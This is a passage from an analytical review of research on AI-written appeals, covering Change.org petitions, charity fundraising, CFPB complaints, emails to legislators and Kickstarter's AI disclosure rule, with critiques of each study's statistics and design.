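Human writers did worse in the one exception. Of the 80 people who read an English advertisement by a person working alone, 25 (31%) gave nothing, compared with 13 of the 80 (16%) who read the mission statement. This is the only such gap among many possible comparisons, so it may well be due to chance.

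The experiment also examined whether a disappointing experience with the assistant in Spanish would discourage bilingual writers from using it in English, and it seems to have done so. Writers who started in Spanish used the drafting feature 10 times for their English advertisement, compared with 28 times for those who started in English. This difference also provided an unplanned test of whether relying more on AI increases donations, and the advertisements that did so raised no more money than the others.

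With groups of 80, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The paper's comparison of men and women implies that individual gifts had a standard deviation of about 55 pence. The difference between two groups of 80 then has a margin of error of about 17 pence, nearly a quarter of the average gift. If the model had raised 12% more than people, as GPT-4.5's posts did against trained writers, the difference would have been about 9 pence, probably too small to detect. The small Llama model is also a weaker writer than GPT-4.5, and newer models have since overtaken both.

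Readers couldn't tell whether AI had been used to write an advertisement. When a person had written the text without AI, 57% of readers thought a language model had written it, compared with 54% when a model had been involved. Readers who thought the text was AI-written were more likely to donate nothing, mainly because of a large difference among Spanish-speaking women. The belief may not have caused this, because readers who weren't moved by an advertisement might have concluded that a machine wrote it.

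Other research gives some support to the finding of no difference. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues report that AI-written and human-written fundraising letters increased donations by similar amounts, as long as nobody disclosed the AI's involvement.

These results are compatible with those of Caffier and colleagues. People may slightly prefer a model's appeal when they can compare it with others, and still give about the same amount when they see only one. Someone who opens a friend's link to a GoFundMe page sees a single appeal, as the WWF readers did, so better prose from a model will probably change little. Someone browsing a list of campaigns is more like the readers who were given six posts and 10 cents. There, a model's small advantage could decide which family gets the donation if the other families on the list haven't used the same model.

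## AI writing tools built into Change.org and a charity crowdfunding site

A model's small advantage over human writers may disappear once everyone uses the same model. Use spread quickly on Change.org, which launched its AI writing tool in October 2023. By mid-December, more than half of the new petitions in the countries that had the tool were AI-written.

The Transparency Project's *Can you trust the information in popular petitions?* (2024) describes how the petition tool worked at the time. People starting a petition could write their own text or ask for a draft. To get a draft, they completed the sentence "I want to…", said why the issue was personal to them, and clicked a button. An OpenAI model then wrote the petition, which they could edit or post as it was.

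### A ten-week head start

Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had Change.org's AI writing tool for ten weeks before Australia got it in mid-December 2023. Corpus and colleagues used this gap as a natural experiment. Two Change.org employees told them that internal logistics had caused the delay, so it did not depend on how well Australian petitions were doing.

The researchers selected 277,496 English-language petitions from these four countries out of the 1.5 million they had collected. The sample covers 65 weeks before April 2023 and the ten weeks when only Australia lacked the tool. It excludes the months in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users.

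The researchers first checked for parallel trends. Before the launch, trends in petition text and outcomes in Australia did not differ significantly from those in the other three countries. India and New Zealand also got the tool late, but their earlier trends did differ, so the main analysis excludes them. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a false launch date of October 2022 and found no effect, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. The results were similar when they left out the United States, used a shorter period before the launch, or compared the United States with a weighted mix of Australia, India and New Zealand.

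The main weakness is that the comparison depends heavily on one country, Australia, which held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks after the launch elsewhere. If the referendum campaign made Australians more willing to sign petitions, the tool would look worse than it was. The paper's confidence intervals reflect variation over time, so they don't fully account for a one-off event like this.

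### Longer petitions that look more alike

The tool clearly changed how petitions were written.

| Text feature | Typical value before launch | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 110 words | about +55 words |
| Reading grade | 8.0 | +1.5 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Similarity between petitions | 0.583 | +0.055 |

With the change in vocabulary, a 50-word passage contained about 42 different words instead of 40. The similarity score measures how alike two petitions are, averaged over many pairs. Each petition therefore tended to use a wider range of words even as petitions became more alike, as one would expect if a single writer with a large vocabulary had started writing most of them.

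For example, fewer than 1% of petition titles contained the verb "implement" before the launch, and 4–5% did afterwards. The jump came around October in the United States, Britain and Canada, and around December in Australia. It is hard to explain this timing without the tool.

Titles also became slightly less concrete, and the text became more positive. More petitions from Britain, Canada and Australia used American spelling or vocabulary. In mid-2024, Change.org briefly switched to a different model, and petitions in four countries became much shorter until it switched again.

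Corpus and colleagues worry that this sameness will make petitions look less authentic. *Change.org Impact, Victories, and Proof Points* (2026) reports that the site notifies over 1,000 government officials a day. A council leader who has read several petitions to "implement" something may pay less attention to the next one, even if its author wrote it without AI. Corpus and colleagues didn't measure how officials responded, so this is only a possibility.

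### Better ratings and weaker predictions

To find out whether the writing had improved, the researchers asked 14 graduate students to rate 417 petitions from before and after the launch. This comparison did not use difference-in-differences. The classifier they built to detect AI-written petitions flagged about 10% of the earlier petitions and 75% of the later ones.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43, and the average for persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. These are large differences, of 0.96 and 0.86 standard deviations. The average later petition was rated better written than about 83% of earlier ones.

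Before the launch, petitions rated one point more persuasive had about 2.8 times the odds of reaching 10 signatures. If persuasive text had caused that difference, a rise of 0.66 points should have doubled the odds. About 38% of petitions in the main sample had reached 10 signatures before the launch, so the share should have risen to roughly 55%, but it didn't rise.

After the launch, an extra point of persuasiveness multiplied the odds by only about 1.5. The odds multiplier for receiving a comment within 30 days fell from 2.4 to 1.2. Better writing was associated with slightly fewer comments after the launch, although the change in that association could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

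This is likely because good writing used to be a sign of a committed author. Someone who wrote 200 well-organised words about a dangerous junction may have belonged to a residents' group. Now a person with no group behind them can get similar text by typing one line into the tool.

### Surveys that never happened

The students rated whether a petition's reasons were believable and convincing, but they didn't know the places or people involved. An invented statistic could therefore have raised a petition's score.

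The tool produced invented statistics. The Transparency Project, a British group that explains the family courts to the public, learned of this from a woman drafting a petition about Cafcass, the agency that advises English family courts on children's welfare. Her draft cited a 2018 survey by the group in which 70% of parents disagreed with how a Cafcass officer had reported their interview. The group had never run such a survey. The woman checked the claim before posting, but she seemed not to have realised that AI had written her draft.

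The group then tried the tool five times:

- One draft said that Cafcass had held over 37,000 interviews in 2020 and gave the agency's website as the source. The group couldn't find the figure there.
- Another cited ombudsman data to claim that more than half of parents' complaints about Cafcass concerned child welfare. The group found a count of complaints but no breakdown by type.
- A third cited a 2018 survey by Family Law Week in which 70% of respondents were unhappy with Cafcass. Family Law Week is a legal publisher that doesn't survey parents, and the group found no trace of the survey.
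- A fourth used statistics from an American organisation that seemed not to exist.
- The last request was for a petition against AI-generated petitions full of made-up facts. The tool wrote that one too, including an account of a false accusation.

Five attempts by one group can't show how common such errors are, and newer models may make fewer of them. The group also looked at existing Change.org petitions about Cafcass and the family courts and found none with obviously invented facts. But the form's design encourages such errors, because a model asked to turn two lines from an unhappy parent into a persuasive petition has no evidence to draw on.

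The form warned users that the draft might be inaccurate and told them to check it. Anyone else is unlikely to check it. Change.org doesn't verify petitions when people post them, according to its help page on *disagreeing with a petition*, which suggests that readers who dispute a claim start a counter-petition. In *This is fake*, Linton (2025) describes giving the tool a story she had made up about a British politician's use of public money. The tool wrote the petition, she posted it, and by her account nobody checked the facts.

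### No more comments, and fewer petitions with 10 signatures

Access to the tool did not improve results.

| Outcome | Share before launch | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| At least one comment within 30 days | 25% | −1.11 points (not significant) |
| At least 10 signatures | 38% | −4.65 points (95% CI −7.74 to −1.55) |

A table in the paper's appendix gives somewhat larger falls, of 1.94 and 5.20 points, but again only the fall in signatures is significant. At higher thresholds for comments and signatures, the results also showed either no change or a decline.

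Two of the researchers' own checks make it less certain that the tool harmed petitions. In one, they adjusted for differences between petitions, such as whether they named a decision-maker, and found no significant change in either outcome. This adjustment may matter because the share of petitions naming a decision-maker fell from 21% before the launch to 11% after it.

The other check included very short petitions, which the main analysis leaves out, and again found that outcomes had not changed. Leaving them out matters because the tool could lower the measured success rate by lengthening short petitions, without making any petition less successful. For example, the main analysis would exclude a student's petition that only said "More pizza at lunch", because it has just one sentence. If the tool expanded that line into several paragraphs about nutrition and student morale, the main analysis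 would include the petition and count it as a failure.

Joke petitions can't fully explain the decline, since the share reaching 10 signatures also fell among petitions on civic topics such as public safety and the environment. Still, the evidence that the tool failed to help is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm. For comments, the upper end of the confidence interval in the appendix is a gain of only 1.1 points.

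### From access to use

The −4.65 points are an access effect, like the 3 points in the Northland example. In the last week before Australia got the tool, the classifier flagged 58% of petitions in the three countries with access. If the tool made no difference to anyone else's petition, the effect per use is

$$\frac{-4.65}{0.58} \approx -8 \text{ points}$$

A group of petitions with a 38% chance of reaching 10 signatures would have had a 30% chance if their authors had used Change.org's AI writing tool.

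However, the classifier also flagged 18% of Australian petitions, presumably because people pasted in text from ChatGPT or something similar. If people elsewhere would have done the same without the tool, the tool raised the share of AI-written petitions by only 40 points. The effect per additional AI-written petition would then be −4.65 ÷ 0.40, or about −12 points. Both figures are rough, because use of the tool was still growing during the ten weeks and 58% is the level at the end.

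Both figures would also exaggerate the harm to users if readers had grown tired of AI-written petitions and started skipping human-written ones too. The same division doesn't work for length because the 55-word change is in the median, which is not an average of users and non-users.

The calculation also assumes that the same sort of people started petitions before and after the launch. An easy tool might attract people with little commitment, whose petitions would fail however they were written. For these extra petitions to lower the success rate from 38% to 33.35%, they would have to increase the total by about 14%, and none could reach 10 signatures. In the main sample, the number of petitions per day was only about 6% higher after the launch.

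Corpus and colleagues also forecast how many people would have started petitions without the tool and found no significant difference from the actual number. But their estimated change of −0.43 has an interval from −2.75 to 1.95 (apparently in standard deviations of the weekly count), which is too wide to rule out an increase. They suspect that the tool helped more people finish petitions they had begun, but only Change.org has the data on abandoned drafts.

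### People who wrote two petitions

To get around the problem of different writers, the researchers followed 4,553 people in the countries with early access who had written a second petition at least six months after their first. Some had the tool for neither petition, some only for the second, and some for both.

| Access to the tool | Odds of a comment on the second petition, relative to the first |
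|---|---|
| Neither petition | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Second petition only | 0.71 |
| Both petitions | 0.60 |

Among people who gained access to the AI tool between their first and second petitions, the share receiving a comment fell from 30% to 25%. The paper reports this as 34% lower odds, but an odds ratio of 0.71 means 29% lower odds. The error seems to come from reading a coefficient on a logarithmic scale, −0.344, as a percentage. Because of the same error, the paper reports that these people's second petitions were 32.6% longer than their first, when they were 39% longer.

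Second petitions did worse in all three groups. Corpus and colleagues attribute part of this to regression to the mean, since people are probably more likely to start a second petition if their first went unusually well, and such luck seldom repeats.

They also conclude that access to AI was associated with significantly worse outcomes among repeat writers, but their figures don't support this. The relevant comparison is between people who gained access and people who never had it, and the gap between 0.71 and 0.87 could easily be chance (ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval about 0.63 to 1.06). For reaching 10 signatures, the ratio is closer to 1, at 0.93. The largest fall was among people who had the tool both times, whose access hadn't changed.

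The repeat writers provide further evidence against a benefit. Writing tools often help weak performers most, so the researchers looked at 3,147 people whose first petitions had received no comments. Those who had the tool for their second petition did no better than those who didn't.

### Thin content, wary readers or lazy authors

Why would better-rated petitions attract no more support? Corpus and colleagues offer three explanations.

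**The petitions may have become more polished without gaining substance.** A model given only two lines about a dangerous junction can't mention the boy who broke his leg there in March. The less concrete titles fit this explanation, although the change was small. The AI-written charity letters that Niu and colleagues tested did as well as human ones even without editing, which is evidence against it, at least for fundraising. But a charity letter can be fairly general, unlike a petition about a junction, which needs local facts.

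**Readers may have suspected that AI wrote the petitions.** Change.org told them nothing about AI during the ten weeks, and its home page didn't mention the tool. But a petition's first 10 signatures come largely from people who know its author, and a sister who gets a link to "Implement Comprehensive Traffic Calming Measures" may know at once that her brother didn't write it. The WWF donors in Biswas and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell AI-written text from human text, but they didn't know the writers. Readers now have more reason for suspicion than they did in 2023. By February 2025 the home page advertised a compelling petition "in minutes", and in January 2026 some visitors saw a version where the only way to start a petition was with AI. The current page, *Change starts here*, has separate buttons for starting a petition and for getting started with AI.

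**Petition authors may have put less effort into sharing.** Corpus and colleagues cite research in which people felt less ownership of text that AI had largely written for them. Someone who doesn't think of a petition as their own may not want to send it to friends. This explanation fits with how petitions spread, but the study has no data on sharing.

Signature counts alone can't distinguish between a petition that was sent to fewer people and one that was less persuasive. Suppose a woman sends her petition to 100 people and 12 sign. With an AI draft, she might send it to only 75 people and get 9 signatures at the same signing rate. She would also get 9 if she sent it to all 100 but the text persuaded only 9% of them. In both cases, the petition misses the threshold of 10.

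Separating them requires knowing how many people saw each petition and how they got there:

| If the cause is | Signatures per reader | Readers the author brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Thin content | Fall, whether or not readers suspect AI | No change |
| Suspicion | Fall mainly among readers who suspect AI | No change |
| Less sharing | No change | Fall |

Change.org probably has most of this information. According to *Change.org's free tools to help you win*, the site shows petition starters whether their signatures came from Facebook, Instagram, email, search or elsewhere. An analysis would have to compare people who arrived from similar sources, since friends who get a personal email are more likely to sign than strangers. Otherwise, an author who stopped emailing friends would seem to have written a less convincing petition.

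A better test would be an experiment in which people write their own Change.org petitions and the site, with their permission, replaces a random half with AI rewrites when they post them. All the writers would have put in the same kind of work, so fewer signatures per reader for the rewrites would suggest that the AI text was the cause. To test the effort explanation, the site could require a random half of the AI tool's users to edit the draft or give more detail first, as Corpus and colleagues suggest, and see whether they share their petitions more. The extra detail might also improve the text, so the researchers would need to count shares as well as signatures.

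For now, less sharing seems the most likely of the three explanations, mainly because the fundraising evidence gives little reason to think that strangers respond worse to unlabelled AI text. The case is circumstantial, though, and more than one of the explanations may be right.

*Change.org leans into AI with $100 million investment* (Primack, 2026) reports that the company has since also found petitions that rely on AI-generated text and images to be less effective than those people make themselves. The company presumably compared petitions by people who chose whether to use AI, so the comparison has the same problem as Maria's and Tom's petitions, because the people who leave everything to AI may be the ones who care least.

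Change.org is nonetheless spending about $100 million to rebuild its petition service around AI. The plan includes more help with drafting, which hasn't worked so far. The new assistant's suggestions of possible endorsers and ways to reach decision-makers look more promising, as do Change.org employees' phone calls to elected officials about local petitions with at least 100 signatures. If authors with AI drafts do less of this outreach themselves, helping them with it could matter more than further improving the prose.

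### Writing assistants on charity sites

Crowdfunding sites have added similar tools. In the one study of their effect on donations, *Impact of Introducing an AI Writing Assistant in Charitable Crowdfunding*, Xiang and Ye (2025) used records from a leading crowdfunding platform and reported that introducing an AI writing assistant reduced fundraising performance.

They had expected this from language expectancy theory, which holds that people are less persuaded when a speaker doesn't use the kind of language they expect from such a speaker. Donors may expect a father raising money for his daughter's surgery to sound upset and a little disorganised. A page that reads like a hospital's annual report may put them off even if they never think of AI. This explanation is similar to the one about thin content, but here the problem is the text's style rather than what it leaves out.

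The result deserves limited weight because the abstract of this short conference paper doesn't give the platform's name, the number of campaigns or the size of the fall. It also doesn't mention a comparison group, without which a fall in donations after the launch could have come from the season or the economy. The researchers looked at whether changes in the text accounted for part of the fall, but the abstract doesn't identify the features. Still, the result is in the same direction as Change.org's and opposite to the 12-point gain that Ye and colleagues predicted for GPT-4's additions to GoFundMe pages.

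JustGiving, a British charity fundraising site, describes its Story Enhancer tool in *AI in Fundraising*. The tool rewrites a fundraiser's story in a tone the fundraiser chooses. About 20% of people creating a page used it, and 98% of users said it made them feel more confident about launching their page. The company gives no figure for the tool's effect on donations.

The confidence figure weighs against the effort explanation, since someone who is embarrassed by their own writing may share a page more readily once AI has improved it. But the figure comes from answers to a company's questions about its own product, and people who feel confident don't necessarily send the link.

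JustGiving also reports that fundraisers can raise up to 65% more if they customise their story, and that 35% leave the standard text in place. The 65% is a correlation, and people who write their own story are probably also more likely to ask their colleagues for money. Still, an AI writing tool seems most likely to help fundraisers who would otherwise keep the standard text, because a draft that at least names the person they are running for is more personal. Fundraisers who would have written their own story may end up with a draft their friends like less.

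## Consumer complaints and letters to legislators written with AI

If AI-written petitions attract few signatures because their authors share them less, AI should help more when an appeal goes straight to the person who decides. Researchers have compared AI-written and human-written text in two kinds of direct appeal, complaints about American financial companies and emails to state legislators.

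### Complaints that companies have to answer

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, collects complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus and forwards them to the companies. A company has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it needs longer, and must report whether it gave the customer monetary relief, non-monetary relief (such as correcting a credit report) or only an explanation. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies responded on time to 99.6% of the complaints they received in 2025.

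Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 and counted either monetary or non-monetary relief as a success. In 2025, 88% of complaints were about credit or consumer reporting, and companies closed 37% of the complaints they received with non-monetary relief and less than 1% with monetary relief.

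The researchers had no record of whether people used AI to write their complaints, so they ran each complaint through a commercial detector. The detector scores the likelihood that AI helped write a text from 0 to 100, based partly on how predictable and repetitive the wording is. Complaints scoring 99 or more counted as "likely AI" and those scoring 5 or less as "likely human", and the main comparison left out the rest. The likely-AI share was close to zero until ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached 9.8% by March 2024.

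In an October 2024 preprint, Shin and colleagues tested the detector on 100 complaints written before ChatGPT and on ChatGPT-edited versions of them. The median score was 0.4 for the originals and 99.7 for the edited versions. But a quarter of the edited versions scored below about 96, so the strict threshold of 99 misses at least a quarter of such texts. The true share of AI-written complaints was therefore probably higher than 9.8%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) used another detection method and estimated the share at 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

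### A gap of 9 points, and what could distort it

After ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of complaints likely written with AI won relief, compared with 39.9% of those likely written by humans. Much of this gap comes from what people complained about and when. With controls for time and for about 200 types of issue, the odds of relief were 1.22 times as high for the likely-AI complaints, which would raise a 39.9% chance to about 45%.

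Random detection errors would make the gap in success rates look too small. Suppose AI-written complaints succeed 50% of the time and human-written ones 40%. If one in ten complaints labeled human was written by AI, the human group's measured success rate rises to 41% and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.

Errors that depend on writing quality are more of a problem. Someone who adds their own angry, rambling sentences to a ChatGPT draft may score below 99, which would leave mainly the tidier texts in the likely-AI group. A paralegal's polished letter might score above 99 without any AI. If tidy letters win more often, both errors would make AI look more effective than it is. The second error is less of a concern because the detector flagged almost nothing before ChatGPT existed.

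Form letters could also distort the comparison. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, compared 3.8 million published complaints and found that 43% were word-for-word copies of at least one other. Many people get these letters from credit repair businesses or social media and use them to get bad marks deleted from credit reports. Complaints based on widely used templates won non-monetary relief 45.8% of the time, compared with 20.6% for other complaints. McKenna thinks AI wrote one letter about identity theft, which opens with "the quiet humdrum of everyday life". People filed it 5,097 times, and 60.1% of the copies won relief.

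Most copies of that letter date from after the period Shin and colleagues studied, but templates were already common by then, making up about 36% of the 2022 complaints that were long enough for McKenna to compare. If a credit repair business has ChatGPT write one letter and files it for a thousand clients, the detector may count a thousand AI successes that resulted more from the business's choice of targets than from the writing. Controlling for the issue and content of a complaint should remove some of this distortion, but the public data don't show who was behind each complaint.

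The main analysis also doesn't control for which company received the complaint, though this may matter little, at least for monetary relief. Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database* describes research by Haendler and Heimer, who analysed nearly two million complaints and found little evidence that differences between companies determine who gets money back.

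### An attempt to deal with self-selection

People who use AI may differ from people who don't in ways that affect their chance of relief. Shin and colleagues tried to get around this with instrumental variables, which change how many people use AI but don't otherwise affect whether they get relief. If areas with higher values of these variables also win more relief, AI use should be the reason.

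The researchers used two instrumental variables, both measured by ZIP code before ChatGPT came out: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Complaints from ZIP codes where either share was higher were more likely to be AI-written. They estimate that using AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Their analysis also suggests that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely than others to get relief, so the researchers call AI an equaliser.

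As a check, the researchers looked at 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. As they had hoped, neither instrument predicted relief in those complaints.

However, the instruments have too little effect on AI use to support such a precise estimate. In the fifth of ZIP codes with the most non-English speakers, about 60% of residents speak another language at home, compared with 4% in the lowest fifth. By the paper's own figures, a difference that large raises the odds of AI use by about 18%, for example from 4.0% of complaints to 4.7%. If AI adds 6.9 points to each of those extra complaints, the relief rate for the whole area rises by

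$$0.007 \times 6.9 \approx 0.05 \text{ points}$$

Each group has about 49,000 complaints, a fifth of the sample, so chance alone could move the difference between them by 0.6 points in either direction. An effect of 0.05 points is therefore too small to detect with the instruments. Most of the precision must come from the ordinary comparison of likely-AI and likely-human complaints, together with assumptions about the form of the statistical correction. The check on older complaints could also have missed a direct effect of 0.5 points, ten times as large.

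The estimated factor by which AI multiplied the odds of relief also fell, from about 3.7 in the 2024 preprint to 1.4 in the published version. The published version added controls for the content of the complaints and changed the correction.

In a further difference-in-differences analysis, relief rates rose 5.7 points more in ZIP codes with at least one likely-AI complaint than in those with none. That difference is too large to be the effect of AI. If a tenth of the complaints in those ZIP codes were AI-written, AI would have had to raise their relief rate by 57 points to account for it. Something else must have increased relief there, possibly template letters.

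The 6.9 points are therefore better read as a carefully adjusted correlation than as a measured effect. The claim that AI is an equaliser relies on the same correction, so it is no better supported.

### The same facts, better written

The researchers' experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. They took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT edit each one to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company, read five on different subjects, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. In a third experiment, the researchers used 50 other complaints and kept the edited versions about as long as the originals.

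| Participants | Gain from ChatGPT's editing |
|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | +0.31 |
| 303 people who had worked in finance | +0.32 |
| 406 people who had worked in finance, texts of equal length | +0.17 |

All three gains are statistically significant. The smallest suggests that some of the benefit in the other experiments came from length, though the complaints also differed.

A pilot study helps to show how much a gain of 0.3 might matter. Another 216 people rated old complaints, half of which had won money. The successful complaints averaged 4.75 and the unsuccessful ones 4.20, a difference of 0.55. The gain from editing was more than half that difference.

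But these are ratings from people who had no money at stake and no records to check. A bank employee can look up whether the bank charged a fee twice, and may care less about how well the customer describes it. The participants were also deciding about money, while most relief in the CFPB data is non-monetary. Clear writing probably helps a complaint, but the experiments don't show how many more complaints would succeed.

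### Emails to 7,200 state legislators

Unlike companies that receive complaints, legislators don't have to answer their email. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe a 2020 experiment that tested whether they would answer emails written by AI. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, on these letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between human and AI text.

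Legislators replied to the AI-written emails almost as often, with a gap of only 2 percentage points overall. The results by issue were:

- **Gun control and health care:** reply rates were virtually identical.
- **Education:** the AI-written emails got more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Policing, reproductive rights and taxes:** the AI-written emails got fewer replies, by about 4 points at most.

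The differences between issues don't support strong conclusions. Each issue had about 2,700 emails of each kind. If legislators answered a fifth of them, the margin of error for each issue's gap in response rates between the two kinds would be about 2 percentage points.

GPT-3 also made mistakes that a current model would rarely make. In one email, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father, and at least one legislator noticed. Kreps and Kriner advise legislators to be suspicious of emails that mention nothing specific about the district, but a real constituent could easily add such details to an AI draft.

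Kreps and Kriner measured a behaviour, whether legislators' offices replied, and they treat a reply as a sign that the office found the email credible. But an office can reply politely without changing its position, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI-written letters persuade legislators.

There seems to be no newer test of the same kind. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich plan to survey the public about whether knowing that AI might write such emails changes how people feel about contacting politicians, according to the Social Science Research Council. The result of repeating the 2020 experiment now is hard to predict, because models write much better but legislators have more reason to suspect that an email was written by AI.

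### Why the results differ from petitions

Access to an AI writing tool didn't help petitions on Change.org, but AI text seems to help consumer complaints and did little harm to emails to legislators. Several differences between these settings could explain the mixed results.

**The author doesn't have to find readers.** This explanation has the most support. Kreps and Kriner sent every email themselves, so the AI-written ones could not be held back by authors who cared less about spreading them. Participants in the complaint experiments and donors who read AI-written charity appeals also read whatever the researchers gave them. In all of these studies, AI text did better than human text or nearly as well. This fits the idea that AI-written petitions do badly because people share them less, but the evidence is indirect because the studies also differ in their readers and in what those readers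 had to do.

No study has compared readers who must respond with similar readers who needn't. The legislators were free to delete the emails, and AI-written ones still did almost as well as human-written ones, so AI text seems able to get a fair hearing from readers who don't have to reply. An obligation to reply may still matter for complaints, because a company that has to write an answer anyway may find it easiest to fix the problem.

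A consumer complaint makes a clear request that the reader can grant. A credit bureau can delete a wrong entry in minutes, while a petition signature only adds to the pressure on someone else. Good writing plausibly matters more when the reader can act on it immediately, but this is conjecture. Testing it would require sending similar texts, some with a specific request and some with a vague one.

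Someone writing a complaint has facts to give the model. A person disputing a $35 fee knows the date, the amount and what the bank said on the phone. ChatGPT can put those facts in order, which is easier than turning two lines into a persuasive petition. The complaint experiments show that presenting existing facts better can raise ratings, but they don't show that a lack of facts makes petitions less successful.

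### What happens when everyone complains

The public can ignore a petition, but people whose job is to handle complaints have to deal with every one. The CFPB received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and 6.6 million in 2025. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for the increase. Companies returned about 470,000 of the 2025 complaints because they suspected fraud, and one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of those. An honest customer's AI-written complaint could also be returned if it resembles a form letter.

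Other public bodies report similar surges. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 instances in which officials or other reputable sources attributed a rise in the number or complexity of requests to AI. For example, some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused these rises. They expect governments to cope, but the quickest remedies, such as fees, also keep out people with good claims.

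AI can also make each request harder to process. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looks at complaints that people without lawyers filed in American federal courts. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those a detector flagged as AI-written cited law about 37% more densely than unflagged ones from the same period. The extra citations may take a judge longer to check, and the comparison doesn't show whether they help anyone win.

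The advantage Shin and colleagues found dates from when fewer than one in ten complaints was visibly AI-written, and it may not have lasted. This will be hard to check, because *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency plans to stop releasing the texts their study used.

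## Kickstarter's AI disclosure rule and donors' reactions to AI labels

In the experiments where AI-written charity appeals did as well as human ones or slightly better, nobody told donors which appeals were AI-written, and they might have reacted differently if they had known. Since August 2023, Kickstarter has required creators to disclose when they have used AI. Researchers have compared tens of thousands of campaigns to see how the rule affected funding, and others have tested AI labels on charity letters and political messages.

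### What creators have to disclose

Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) explains the disclosure rule that took effect on 29 August 2023. Creators who use AI to generate images, text or anything else must say how they use it, and which parts of the project will be their own work and which will be AI-generated. People building AI tools must describe the data they plan to use and how its sources handle consent and credit. Staff review these projects, and the answers appear on the project page under the heading "Use of AI". Kickstarter may suspend a project that doesn't disclose AI properly.

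Kickstarter's rule covers the whole project, not just the appeal for money. A "Use of AI" section would appear on the page for a card game with AI-generated pictures, an app that uses AI to track sleep, or a handmade chess set whose maker had ChatGPT write the campaign page.

Kickstarter backers are also more like customers than donors. Graphic Policy's *Kickstarter Attacks Adult Comics While Updating its Rules* (2026) reprints the site's rules, which don't allow projects to raise money for charity.

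### A 40% fall in funds

Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, treated Kickstarter's AI disclosure rule as a natural experiment. They collected 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024 and compared those that involved AI with the rest.

Projects had no "Use of AI" section before the rule, so Wang and Liang used a list of 132 terms to find AI projects in both years. The list included technical terms such as "neural network", expressions that creators used, and the names of models such as ChatGPT. They counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one term, and about 15% of projects did.

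They then estimated a difference-in-differences regression:

$$\log(1+Y) = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{AI} + \beta_2\,\text{After} + \beta_3\,(\text{AI} \times \text{After}) + \text{controls} + \epsilon$$

Y is the money pledged or the number of backers. "AI" is 1 for an AI-related project, and "After" is 1 for a project that ended after the rule began. The controls include the funding goal, the category, the length of the text and the creator's earlier successes. β₃ is the change in Y among AI-related projects minus the change among other projects.

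For money, β₃ was −0.507. Because the outcome is a logarithm, the percentage change is

$$e^{-0.507} - 1 = -39.8\%$$

An AI-related project that would otherwise have raised $2,000 would therefore have raised about $1,200. The number of backers fell by 23.9%, and the chance of reaching the goal fell by 5.7 percentage points. The amount raised fell by a larger percentage than the number of backers, so the average pledge must also have fallen, by about a fifth.

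The two groups had followed similar trends in the year before the rule, as this method requires. The result was nearly the same when Wang and Liang dated projects by when they launched instead of when they ended.

### Why the label may not explain the whole fall

Wang and Liang describe the 39.8% as the loss to projects that disclosed AI, but most projects in their AI-related group probably disclosed nothing. Only 1,220 of the 20,514 projects that ended after the rule had a disclosure, and the keyword list classed 1,185 of those as AI-related. If AI-related projects were as common after the rule as in the whole sample, there were about 3,060, and fewer than 40% of them had a disclosure. Some of the others may have broken the rule, but the list would also include projects that mention AI without using it, such as a comic about a neural network that runs a spaceship.

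If the projects without a disclosure lost nothing, those with one must have lost about 73% to produce the average fall. The researchers' check also gives a figure well above 39.8%. They matched each project with a disclosure to a similar project from before the rule, then compared the change with the change in an equally large group without disclosures. Funds fell by 63% and backers by 47%. But the matched projects from before the rule may not have used AI at all, so this check combines the effect of using AI with the effect of disclosing it.

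The kind of project that mentions AI probably changed as well. ChatGPT came out a few months into the study period, and AI tools for text and pictures spread quickly after that. A typical AI project may have been a gadget that used machine learning in 2022, but a quickly generated colouring book by 2024. Before the rule, AI-related projects raised about 25% more than comparable projects, and afterwards they raised about 25% less. An influx of quickly made projects could cause such a reversal even if no backer read a disclosure. Similar trends before the rule don't exclude this explanation, because the influx could have come later.

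Backers may also have moved their money from AI projects to others, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. This matters less because few projects were AI-related. If projects in the two groups usually raise similar amounts and every lost dollar went to another project, the true fall would still be about 36%.

The study is therefore good evidence that AI-related projects began to do worse around the time of the rule, but weaker evidence that the disclosures caused the decline.

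### Detail helps and enthusiasm hurts

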